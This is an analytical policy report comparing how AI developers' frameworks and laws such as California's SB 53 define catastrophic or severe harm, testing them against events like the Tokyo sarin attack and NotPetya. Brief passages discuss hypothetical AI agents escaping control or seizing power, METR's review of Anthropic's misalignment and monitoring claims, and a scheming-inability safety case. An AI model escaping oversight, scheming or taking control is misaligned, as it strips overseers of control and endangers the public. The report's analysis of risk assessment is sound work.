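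| Anthropic, September 2023 | Thousands of deaths, as an example | Not mentioned | Hundreds of billions of dollars, as an example | Damage | No | Model directly causes the harm |
| OpenAI beta, December 2023 | "Many individuals" | Yes, severe harm | Hundreds of billions of dollars | Economic damage | No | Not specified |
| EU AI Act, systemic risk, 2024 | No figure | Yes, as harm to health | No figure | Not limited to money; includes rights and society | No | Risk is specific to the most capable models |
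| SB 1047, August 2024, vetoed | "Mass casualties" | Probably | At least $500 million | Damage | No, for a series of cyberattacks | Model causes or materially enables the harm |
| Amazon, by March 2025 | No figure | Not specified | No figure | "Public safety" | No | Model crosses a capability threshold |
| OpenAI version 2, April 2025 | Thousands | Yes, grave injury | Hundreds of billions of dollars | Economic damage | No | Frontier AI opens a plausible path to the harm |
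| RAISE Act as first passed, 2025 | 100 or more | Yes, serious injury | At least $1 billion | Rights in money or property | No | Developer is a "substantial factor" in harm done by a user |
| SB 53 draft, July 2025 | More than 100 | Yes, serious injury | More than $1 billion | Rights in money or property | No, a "scheme" also counts | Model materially contributes |
| xAI, February and August 2025 | More than 100 deaths | No | Over $1 billion | "Damages" | No | Request creates a foreseeable risk of certain attacks |
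| NVIDIA, August 2025 | Not part of the score | No | Not part of the score | None | No | Not specified |
| SB 53, September 2025; later New York, Illinois and, until June 2026, xAI | More than 50 | Yes, serious injury | More than $1 billion | Property, including intangible property | Yes | Model materially contributes through listed conduct |
| Microsoft, February 2026 | No figure | Not specified | No figure | National security and "at-scale" public safety | No | Model gives significant help, for example with weapons |
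| Meta, April 2026 | "Large-scale casualties" | Probably | "Significant financial loss" | Financial | No | Model substantially contributes to a listed scenario |
| Google DeepMind, April 2026 | No figure | Not specified | No figure | Not specified | No | Model adds expected harm "at severe scale" |
| Barrett and colleagues, 2026 | 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties | Yes | More than $1 billion | Any financial loss | Yes | Model could cause the harm in a given deployment |
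| OpenAI compliance framework, May 2026 | More than 50 deaths | No | $1 billion | Property damage or losses | Yes | Model materially contributes |
| Anthropic proposal, June 2026 | "Significant" death | Yes | "Significant" damage | Damage | Only by reference to SB 53 | Model materially contributes |
| xAI, June 2026 | No figure | Not specified | No figure | Also rights and society | No | Model's capabilities or behaviour lead to the harm |
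| Anthropic policy, July 2026 | No general figure; COVID-19 for novel weapons | Not specified | No figure | Not specified | No | Depends on the threat |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026, a bill | More than 50 | Yes, serious injury | More than $1 billion | Property, including intangible property | Yes | As in SB 53, with a broader weapons clause |

SB 53 states its definition twice, with the same figures but a different scope. In AGORA's copy of the law, the version for safety frameworks and incident reports refers to a "frontier model", meaning one trained with more than 10^26 operations, while the version for employees who report dangers refers to any "foundation model". If a frontier developer's smaller model could help someone make a nerve agent, a safety employee who reported the danger might have legal protection, even though the developer's published framework would not have to cover that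 model.

### Eight events

The table below assumes that an AI model materially contributed to each event, in whatever way suits the event. The last two rows are the software failures that Barrett and colleagues used to test Google DeepMind's safety case.

| Event | SB 53 | OpenAI version 2 | OpenAI compliance figure | xAI, August 2025 | Barrett and colleagues | Risk that EU signatories must assess |
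|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokyo sarin attack, 1995 | Yes, narrowly | No | No | No | Only if mild cases count | Yes |
| NotPetya cyberattack, 2017 | Doubtful | No | Probably | Probably | Yes | Yes |
| Attacks of 11 September 2001 | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Not automatically |
| Pandemic on the scale of COVID-19 | Yes, if from a weapon | Yes | Yes | Yes, if from a weapon | Yes | Yes |
| 20,000 frauds of $50,000 each | No | No | No | No | No | Not automatically |
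| Manipulated national election | No | No | No, but the document covers it | No | No | Yes |
| CrowdStrike outage, 2024 | Probably not | No | Possibly | No | Yes | Not automatically |
| Knight Capital failure, 2012 | No | No | No | No | No | Not automatically |

The attacks of 11 September meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm but not California's definition of catastrophic risk, even though OpenAI's minimum number of casualties is at least 40 times California's.

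OpenAI also tracks a risk only if it is "net new", meaning that existing tools do not already make the outcome possible "at that scale, by that threat actor, or for that cost". Aum Shinrikyo, the sect behind the Tokyo attack, employed trained chemists and built its own sarin plant. The same attack by a similar group would not be net new, but it could be if two untrained people carried it out with a model's help. The table is based only on the size and kind of harm, not on this test.

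### Tokyo: injuries and deaths

On 20 March 1995, members of Aum Shinrikyo released sarin, a nerve agent, on five underground trains in Tokyo. The usual count is 13 deaths, or 14 including a woman who died in 2020 after 25 years of severe disability. About 5,500 people went to hospital. Doctors classed 17 of them as critical, 37 as severe and 984 as moderately ill, many with eye problems. Most of the others had mild symptoms or none.

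The 54 critical and severe cases exceed California's floor of 50, even if they include everyone who later died. But the margin is only four people, and SB 53 does not define "serious injury". If a court also counted the moderate cases, the total would be over 1,000. The draft that the State Assembly analysed in July 2025 set the floor at more than 100 people, so it probably would not have covered the attack unless moderate cases counted.

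Under OpenAI's definition, severe harm means thousands of people killed or gravely injured. The attack, with about 1,000 moderate or worse cases, falls well short of that. It also falls short of the number of deaths specified in OpenAI's compliance framework, but that document still covers such an attack through California's definition.

Some policies would cover the attack because of the weapon used, regardless of the number of casualties. xAI says its models apply stronger safeguards when a user tries to make common chemical warfare agents, which would include sarin. Anthropic's proposal to governments follows California's definition of catastrophic risk, but the four kinds of risk that Anthropic wants developers to test for include biological weapons and not chemical ones. A developer could therefore follow the proposed testing rules without testing whether its model helps people make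 sarin.

### NotPetya: property and lost business

NotPetya was malicious software that Russian military hackers spread in June 2017 through an update to a Ukrainian accounting program. It wiped computers in Ukraine and then in companies around the world. The White House estimated the total damage at more than $10 billion. The shipping company Maersk, which lost up to $300 million, had to reinstall about 45,000 computers and 4,000 servers.

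Most of NotPetya's $10 billion cost came from interrupted business. At an assumed $1,000 per computer and $10,000 per server, replacing all of Maersk's machines would have cost $85 million, less than a third of the company's loss, and Maersk could reuse much of the equipment. SB 53 counts property damage but not lost trade, so the $10 billion total does not establish whether NotPetya exceeded the law's $1 billion threshold.

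Whether NotPetya's damage would reach the property-loss threshold in California's SB 53 depends on how a court would value the data it destroyed at thousands of organisations. The law includes intangible property. The drug company Merck claimed about $1.4 billion under property insurance that covered damaged data and software, and its insurers argued in court mainly that the policies excluded acts of war. The case is some evidence that destroyed data can be a very large property loss, but it depended on the wording of private contracts, not on SB 53's definition.

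Under SB 53, a cyberattack also counts only if the model carries it out without meaningful human oversight. If hackers had used a model only to write NotPetya, the attack probably would not count, even though the software then spread by itself. It could count if a model had planned and launched the attack alone.

Barrett and colleagues count financial losses of any kind, so NotPetya is clearly severe by their definition. OpenAI's compliance framework refers to "property damages or losses", and "losses" could include lost business. NotPetya is far too small to meet the company's other definition, since $10 billion is 5% of $200 billion.

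### 11 September and a pandemic: the cause of the harm

The hijackers of 11 September 2001 killed 2,977 people. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York estimated the cost to the city at $33 billion to $36 billion by June 2002, including about $21.6 billion for property damage and cleanup. Both the deaths and the property damage far exceed California's thresholds.

The September 11 attacks still would not meet SB 53's definition if a model had helped the hijackers choose flights, avoid suspicion and learn to fly. People carried out the killings, the aircraft were not chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and the model would have remained under its user's control. If a model had hacked the aircraft and steered them into the buildings by itself, the deaths would count.

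The September 11 attacks would meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm, because they killed 2,977 people and the definition covers harm to "thousands" without listing the conduct that must cause it. But OpenAI tracks only biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement, so no capability threshold in the Preparedness Framework would apply to help with planning a hijacking. The four categories in OpenAI's compliance framework do not clearly include it either. OpenAI may well address such requests through its ordinary usage rules, and a model might add little to what hijackers can already do. Still, a definition based only on the size of the harm does not determine what a company tests.

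The COVID-19 pandemic far exceeded every numerical threshold. Countries reported about seven million deaths. The World Health Organization estimated that 14.9 million more people than expected died in 2020 and 2021 alone, including deaths that countries missed and deaths the pandemic caused indirectly. The International Monetary Fund projected that nearly $14 trillion in output would be lost by the end of 2024. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons refers to consequences comparable to COVID-19, so its benchmark could be about seven million deaths or twice as many, depending on the count.

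The origin of the pandemic matters much more for SB 53. The definition applies if a model gave terrorists expert-level help to create and release the pathogen. If a model instead helped a university laboratory modify a virus for vaccine research and the virus escaped, even 15 million deaths probably would not make this a catastrophic risk under the California law, because nobody was making a weapon and the model did not evade anyone's control. OpenAI describes its weapons category more broadly, as "attacks or accidents", following the wording of the EU Code of Practice.

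A list of conduct is defensible because developers can see from it which abilities to test for, and they don't have to plan for every disaster in which somebody consulted a chatbot. But a list excludes whole kinds of harm, so SB 53 would not cover the hijackings or the laboratory accident however low its casualty threshold was.

### The frauds: one incident or a total

Twenty thousand frauds of $50,000 each add up to $1 billion. This would not be an extraordinary amount of crime, since the FBI received reports of $16.6 billion in losses from internet crime in 2024.

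SB 53 excludes the frauds for two reasons. The total loss must be more than $1 billion, so it is one dollar too low, and each fraud is probably a separate incident. An extra dollar of loss would change only the first. Under the July 2025 draft, which counted a "scheme, or course of conduct", that extra dollar could have been enough for the frauds to qualify.

In February 2025, hackers stole about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit, a theft the FBI attributed to North Korea. If a model had carried it out without human oversight, the theft would probably have met California's definition, because cryptocurrency is intangible property and the loss came from one incident. A model that took $50,000 from each of 20,000 households could do more harm to ordinary people, since few of them could absorb the loss as easily as a large company.

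Courts can also disagree about what counts as one event. After 11 September, the leaseholder of the World Trade Center and its insurers disputed whether the two aircraft strikes were one insured "occurrence" or two. The policies paid up to about $3.5 billion per occurrence. In 2004, one jury found that some insurers owed payment for one occurrence, and another found that other insurers owed it for two. The policies were worded differently, whereas SB 53 does not define "single incident".

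Of the current company policies, Meta's fits the frauds best because it includes large-scale scams among its catastrophic outcomes. OpenAI's compliance framework could cover a model that ran the frauds by itself, because it lists autonomous theft as an example of loss of control. However, the frauds would not reach the framework's $1 billion figure for a single incident.

### The election: harm with no body count

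A manipulated election may cause no deaths or physical damage. Romania had a similar case in December 2024, when its Constitutional Court annulled the first round of a presidential election after intelligence reports described a coordinated online campaign for the candidate who won that round. It is unclear how many votes the campaign changed. The most direct harm was having to hold the election again.

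SB 53 excludes a manipulated election because it involves no casualties and little or no loss of property, and because the law's list of crimes contains murder, assault, extortion and theft but not election fraud. OpenAI's term "economic damage" is more flexible. If the election produced a government whose policies kept output 1% lower for five years in a $4 trillion economy, the loss would total $200 billion. But economists could argue for decades about whether the campaign had decided the election and whether the government had caused the loss. OpenAI also requires harm in a tracked category to be measurable and either immediate or impossible to remedy, which makes the election even less likely to qualify.

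OpenAI's voluntary policy no longer covers persuasion, as Goldman and Kahn reported. Its compliance framework lists election interference but doesn't say how large the effect must be to count. Microsoft now tracks whether a model can distort beliefs "at scale". Neither company's wording distinguishes between changing 500 votes in a village election and five million in a national one.

Election manipulation could be measured by the number of voters deceived, the number of votes changed or the margin of victory. A campaign that changed 10,000 votes might decide a close election but not a landslide. None of the definitions in the table uses such a measure, so the policies that cover manipulation rely on judgement, and the definitions based on deaths and money do not cover it.

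### The money set against one person

The US Department of Transportation's value of a statistical life was $13.7 million in 2024 prices, which can be compared with the sums per person that these definitions imply.

| Definition | Calculation | Money per person | Multiple of $13.7 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | $1 billion ÷ 50 | $20 million | 1.5 |
| SB 53 draft and xAI, 2025 | $1 billion ÷ 100 | $10 million | 0.7 |
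| OpenAI version 2 | $200 billion ÷ 2,000 | $100 million | 7.3 |

OpenAI's result is approximate because OpenAI states its figures in words. If "thousands" meant 5,000 people instead of 2,000, the result would be $40 million. If "hundreds of billions" meant $500 billion and "thousands" still meant 2,000, it would be $250 million.

The value of a statistical life is based on what people will pay to reduce a small risk of death, not on the price of a particular person. For example, if 100,000 people would each pay $137 to lower their chance of dying this year by one in 100,000, they would together pay $13.7 million to prevent one expected death. The department uses the figure to decide whether a safety measure, such as a crash barrier, is worth its cost.

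The two floors in each definition are alternatives, and a drafter may choose them for different reasons. A floor of 50 people excludes most road accidents, and a floor of $1 billion excludes most computer failures. The ratios in the table therefore may not show how much money a drafter considers equivalent to harm to one person.

OpenAI's thresholds make it much harder for a purely economic harm to qualify as severe than for a deadly one. Its floor of 2,000 deaths corresponds to about $27 billion at the department's value, but its floor for economic harm is $200 billion. A cyberattack that cost $150 billion would not be severe, although that loss would correspond to almost 11,000 statistical deaths. A company could defend this difference by arguing that deaths, unlike economic losses, are irreversible. OpenAI does not give that reason, and its floor for deaths is also high.

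SB 53 counts a serious injury the same as a death, so "$20 million per life" is an inaccurate description of the law. The Department of Transportation values preventing a "serious" injury at 10.5% of a statistical life and a "critical" one at 59.3%. By that scale, 51 serious injuries correspond to about $73 million and 51 deaths to about $700 million, yet both exceed the same threshold in SB 53. Counting injuries fully is sensible if the purpose is to include attacks like the one in Tokyo, where luck and medical care can decide who survives.

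Neither SB 53 nor OpenAI adds harm to people and financial damage together. An attack that killed 45 people and destroyed $900 million of property would fall below both of California's thresholds, although the combined harm would be about $1.5 billion at the department's value per death.

### "Catastrophic" below "severe"

California's SB 53 sets a far lower threshold for "catastrophic" risk than OpenAI's voluntary policy sets for "severe" harm, even though a catastrophe is worse than a severe harm in ordinary English. A chemical attack that killed 300 people would be catastrophic under SB 53 but not severe under OpenAI's policy. The same is true of an attack that killed anywhere from 51 to 1,999 people, if "thousands" in OpenAI's definition means at least 2,000 and the damage stays below OpenAI's economic threshold.

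Definitions also vary within a single company. OpenAI gives two different figures for "severe harm", and Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" in two senses. The Tokyo attack was a catastrophe under California's definition, which Anthropic recommends to governments, but even the attacks of 11 September might not be one under the plain meaning of Anthropic's own policy.

Assigning each term a number would not put them in a single order, because the definitions also count different things. The attacks of 11 September meet OpenAI's definition of "severe" but not California's definition of "catastrophic", and the Tokyo attack meets only California's.

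## Whether risk assessments can be compared without a shared severity scale

When Anthropic reports that a risk is low and OpenAI reports that it has sufficiently minimised one, a customer or legislator can use the two findings to judge whose models are safer only if both concern harms of about the same size.

A finding of low risk means that the probability of a harm above some size is small enough to accept, and the company's definition determines that size. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets the threshold at thousands of casualties and California's SB 53 at more than 50, while Anthropic and Google DeepMind give no general figure. Two companies can therefore both truthfully report low risk even though one company's finding covers a much narrower range of harms.

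Two risk assessments can also seem to disagree when they don't. If both rate a chemical attack that kills 300 people as fairly likely, the one that uses California's severity threshold will report a worrying risk, while the one that uses OpenAI's may report a low one.

### One model, two floors

An exceedance probability is the chance, over a stated period, of a harm at least as large as a stated size. Insurers use these probabilities for floods and earthquakes, where small events are common and very large ones are rare. For many kinds of disaster, the chance falls roughly as a power of the size:

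P(more than x deaths) = P(more than 50 deaths) × (50 ÷ x)^a

The exponent a determines how quickly the chance falls as the death toll rises. Suppose a model has a 1% chance per year of contributing to an incident that kills more than 50 people. A toll of 2,000 is 40 times as high. If the exponent is 0.5, the chance of exceeding 2,000 deaths is 1% divided by the square root of 40, or about 0.16%. If the exponent is 1, it is 1% divided by 40, or 0.025%. A company that considered anything below 0.2% per year "low" could therefore call the risk "low" with a floor of 2,000 deaths but not with a floor of 50, even though the model, its users and its safeguards are the same.

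The thresholds differ more for money, where OpenAI's is at least 200 times California's. With the same exponents, a 1% chance of exceeding California's threshold corresponds to about a 0.07% or 0.005% chance of exceeding OpenAI's. These estimates don't adjust for the different kinds of loss the two definitions cover.

Readers can't use a single exponent to convert every finding from one company's floor to another's, because the exponent differs between dangers. A chemical weapon that kills 50 people is unlikely to kill 2,000, but a contagious disease that kills 50 may well go on to do so. The table compares two invented models, the first with an exponent of 1.5 and the second with an exponent of 0.1.

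| Model | Chance per year of more than 50 deaths | Chance per year of more than 2,000 deaths |
|---|---|---|
| A, mainly a chemical weapons risk | 1% | 0.004% |
| B, mainly a contagious disease risk | 0.2% | 0.14% |

Model A is five times as risky as model B at California's severity floor, but model B is about 35 times as risky as model A at OpenAI's. A customer who wanted the safer model would therefore choose B using California's floor and A using OpenAI's.

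The same mathematics can support a high floor. Suppose the exponent is 0.5 and the worst possible incident kills 10 million people. About 84% of the incidents that kill more than 50 people kill fewer than 2,000, but those smaller incidents account for only about 1% of the expected deaths. OpenAI could reasonably say that its floor covers nearly all of the expected deaths. With an exponent of 1, however, the smaller incidents account for about 30%, which is much harder to ignore.

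### Three objections, and where they hold

Companies mostly assess capabilities rather than outcomes, so the severity floor may make little difference to their conclusions. OpenAI's two documents support this objection, because their capability levels for weapons are almost the same even though one floor is at least 40 times the other. If two companies run similar tests of whether a model can help a novice make a known pathogen, and both find that it can't, a reader can compare the results without knowing how many deaths either company uses as its floor.

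This objection works for deciding whether a model needs safeguards. Once a model has crossed a threshold, the company also has to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and a capability test can't settle that. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agreed that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on 15 July were low. But they doubted the company's conclusion about capability, and thought those models might plausibly have crossed its early warning threshold already.

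A more damaging objection is that nobody knows the probabilities well enough for the floor to matter. A factor of 40 matters little if estimates of the same risk differ by a factor of 1,000. Anterola and colleagues, for instance, found the evidence on biological weapons too thin to support any numerical estimate. Safeguards can also fail in ways a risk estimate may not anticipate. Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats without its bioweapon filters in a lapse from May 2025 to April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

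For biology, the uncertainty probably matters more than the floor, but readers still need the floor to know how severe a harm must be to count in an estimate. Uncertainty can also push an estimate in either direction, while a higher floor always lowers the probability. A company could state its floor in one sentence, whereas better estimates may take years of research.

An engineered pandemic would pass every numerical floor. If four out of five outbreaks that killed 50 people went on to kill 2,000, a 1% risk at the lower floor would be 0.8% at the higher one, and the choice of floor would hardly matter. This reasoning works for contagious diseases but not for toxins or chemical weapons. Several companies assess biological and chemical weapons as one category, so a single verdict can cover some dangers for which the floor matters and others for which it doesn't.

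Outside biology, many plausible harms would meet one framework's minimum threshold but not another's. The total cost of NotPetya, for example, lies between California's threshold and OpenAI's. Fraud is even harder to compare, because a company that adds up the thefts in a campaign and one that applies California's single-incident rule would reach different conclusions from the same evidence.

Companies have no common unit for manipulation risk. One company might consider the risk low because its model cannot swing a national election, and another because its model persuades only one person in 1,000. The formula above could not convert either finding into the other.

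An AI system that permanently took control from humanity would exceed every floor, as a pandemic would. But loss of control also includes much smaller events, such as the break-in at Hugging Face. For cases in between, such as an AI agent escaping and destroying $5 billion of data, the choice of floor could determine whether the harm is severe enough to count. The kind of sabotage that concerns Anthropic has no death toll to compare with any floor.

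### Three verdicts on cyberattacks

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each address cyberattacks in at least one of their frameworks, so cyberattacks should be one of the easier categories to compare. The table lists the published verdicts on the most similar questions.

| Company | Verdict | Size of harm it refers to |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, September 2026 | Astra's cyber capability is Critical, but its safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm | Thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage |
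| Anthropic, August 2026 | No rating among the Risk Report's three main threats | None for cyberattacks in the voluntary policy; SB 53's figures for duties under that law |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro did not reach the critical capability level | Additional expected harm "at severe scale", with no figure |

Anthropic's Risk Report concentrates on misalignment, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* discusses the same three threats. Anthropic does cover cyberattacks in its compliance framework, where a verdict under SB 53 would have to use that law's definition.

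Google DeepMind's finding is the oldest of the three, and the company has since released newer models. Unlike OpenAI's, it depends partly on expected harm and not only on capability. The table therefore doesn't show that Gemini 3 Pro was safer than Astra, although Astra may well be more capable.

Suppose each company had a model with a 2% chance per year of carrying out, by itself, a cyberattack that destroyed $20 billion of property but killed nobody, and that this was the worst harm the model could cause. The damage would be 20 times SB 53's $1 billion floor. OpenAI could truthfully say that the model posed no risk of severe harm as its voluntary policy defines the term. Google DeepMind would have to decide whether an attack of that size, or an expected loss of $400 million a year, was "severe". Anthropic's voluntary policy has no cyber threshold.

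OpenAI would probably still require safeguards for such a model, because the abilities behind the attack could be rated High or Critical. The floor matters when the company decides whether those safeguards are good enough. If the safeguards lowered the yearly chance of the attack from 2% to 1%, the remaining risk would be serious by California's standard but would not count against release under OpenAI's definition of severe harm.

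### How much risk companies say they will accept

Even if companies shared a minimum threshold for severe harm, readers would not know what probability each company considers low. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, which predates Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite of its policy, has the most detailed evidence on this. Researchers at SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies AI risk management, and their colleagues scored the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria. They took the criteria from a risk management scheme that draws on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. At least two other researchers checked the initial scores for consistency.

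*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* defines risk tolerance as the maximum risk a company is willing to accept, which the company should express as both a probability and a severity. None of the 12 companies did so. OpenAI received 10% for putting numbers on severe harm without a probability. Overall scores for setting a risk tolerance were 22% for Meta, 16% for OpenAI, 13% for xAI and below 10% for almost all the others.

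A company could score well without giving a number. Meta received 75% for describing its risk tolerance in qualitative terms, because it listed catastrophic outcomes in each area of risk. On the same criterion, xAI received 50% for its figure of more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damages, partly because that figure did not cover loss of control. Google DeepMind received 10% because it had not defined "severe harm". Companies scored higher for stating their tolerance clearly, but Meta's scenarios and xAI's figure had no common unit, so a reader could not use them to compare the companies' models.

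The researchers also found that no company published probability or severity scores for its models of how particular harms could happen. Cohere, a Canadian developer, came closest by rating the likelihood and severity of various harms from low to very high. But its framework had the lowest overall score, 8%, so a company can be relatively open about severity and still neglect most other parts of risk management.

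The study is limited evidence of what companies do now. The researchers scored only published frameworks, so they could have missed stronger internal practices. They also checked whether a commitment was present, not whether it was well designed. SaferAI had helped one of the companies, G42, write its framework. Several companies have since revised their frameworks. xAI, for example, has removed the figure that earned it partial credit, so it might score lower on that criterion today. The low scores partly reflect how young the field is, since the criteria come from industries with decades of experience.

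### What METR agreed was low

Outside review of a company's reasoning doesn't by itself make its risk assessment comparable with another company's. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), by researchers at METR, assesses Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low as of July 2026. The researchers' best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

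The review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Some examples withheld from the public led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions in response to its comments. Anthropic gave METR much better access for METR's November review of automated research, including extensive non-public data.

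METR was assessing Anthropic's claim, so "catastrophic" most naturally has Anthropic's "plain meaning", with no minimum number of deaths. The November review's main conclusion, on automated research, also gives no figure for "catastrophic risks".

Because the figure is missing, METR's agreement with Anthropic doesn't show that METR would call the risk low for all harms above California's floor. A model with limited capabilities is probably far from being able to destabilise the world, but it might be able to cause an outage as costly as CrowdStrike's. METR's reason for agreeing is therefore stronger for the largest harms than for those just above the floor.

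Some of Anthropic's findings don't need a severity figure. Anthropic considers it "very unlikely" that its models have severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has discovered. This is a claim about the models themselves, and another company could report the same kind of estimate for its own models. By contrast, Anthropic's claim that the expected harm from known misalignment is low depends on how much harm that misalignment could do.

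Comparing one company's reports over time is also easier. According to The Next Web, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment "very low" in February 2026 and "low" in August. If the company used "catastrophic" in the same way both times, readers can tell that the estimated risk went up without knowing the size of the harm. They can't compare Anthropic's "low" with OpenAI's in this way, because they can't assume that the two companies mean the same thing by "catastrophic".

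### Three remedies and what they would cost

Companies could use SB 53's figures as a common floor when reporting their risks, whatever their own policies say. This would be the easiest change to introduce, because California, New York and Illinois already use the definition, and OpenAI and Anthropic refer to it in their compliance frameworks. In the example of the two invented models, readers would at least know that both percentages in the first column referred to the same size of harm.

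They would not see the second column, though, and might choose the model with the far greater risk of a pandemic. Companies would also have to gather evidence about many more small attacks, which could take staff away from work on the worst dangers. If they adopted the whole definition and not just its figures, they would leave out manipulation, most frauds and many attacks that a person carries out with a model's help. A common floor also does not define "low", so one company might use the word for a chance of one in 100 and another for one in a million.

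A company could instead estimate the yearly probability of exceeding each of several floors, such as 50, 2,000, 100,000 and 10 million deaths, with similar floors for financial damage. Readers who preferred California's floor could use the first estimate, and those who preferred OpenAI's could use the second. Unlike an estimate for a single floor, these estimates would show when one model was riskier for smaller attacks and another for larger ones. Companies would not have to agree on what "severe" or "catastrophic" means, or on researchers' proposed severity scales.

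The drawback is that companies would have to publish probabilities that nobody can check against experience. If the chance of an event is one in 10,000 per year, a company could report one in a million and still see no such event for decades. Presenting guesses as small percentages might also make them look more scientific than they are. Companies might make their estimates as vague as possible for fear that a plaintiff would quote them in court after an attack. Giving ranges such as "between one in 1,000 and one in 100,000" would be more honest than giving exact figures, but two companies' ranges would often overlap so much that readers couldn't rank them.

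Severity bands would be most useful for cyberattacks and chemical weapons, where plausible attacks range from well below the existing floors to well above them. They would add less for contagious diseases, because the estimates for 50 and 2,000 deaths might be almost the same. For manipulation, companies would need bands based on something other than deaths or money, such as the number of voters deceived.

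A less ambitious option would be to require any company that calls a risk low to state how large a harm it means, over what period, and compared with what baseline. For example, a company might write that it considers an incident with more than 1,000 deaths unlikely in the next 12 months, counting only the risk its model adds to what people could already do with other tools.

The period a risk estimate covers matters because a 1% chance per year becomes almost 10% over ten years. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* recommends that reviewers also ask how long a safety argument remains valid and why. A model's situation can change quickly when its developer gives it new tools or uses it in more parts of the company.

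The baseline can change the answer even more. Suppose ten companies release similar models, and together the models raise the yearly chance of a major attack from 1% to 3%. If any one company withdrew its model, attackers could use the other nine, so each company could say that its own model added almost no risk. All ten companies could be right even though the risk had tripled. When SaferAI and its colleagues assessed the frameworks, Anthropic's policy had a similar provision. It allowed the company to consider lowering its required safeguards if another developer had released a similarly dangerous model without equivalent protections, on the grounds that "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". OpenAI had a comparable clause.

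Requiring each company to state the size of harm, period and baseline it used would add little work, since a company must have some size of harm in mind when it calls a risk low. But the assessments would still not be comparable if each company chose different ones. A company could also set a very high minimum size of harm to make its finding sound better. Readers could see that choice, which they often cannot do now, and a regulator could ask for a new estimate with a lower minimum.

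The statement is the best place to start, because it would help in every category of risk and doesn't require estimates that companies can't make. Where deaths or financial losses can be counted, regulators could then ask for rough probabilities in two bands, one starting at California's figures and the other at OpenAI's.
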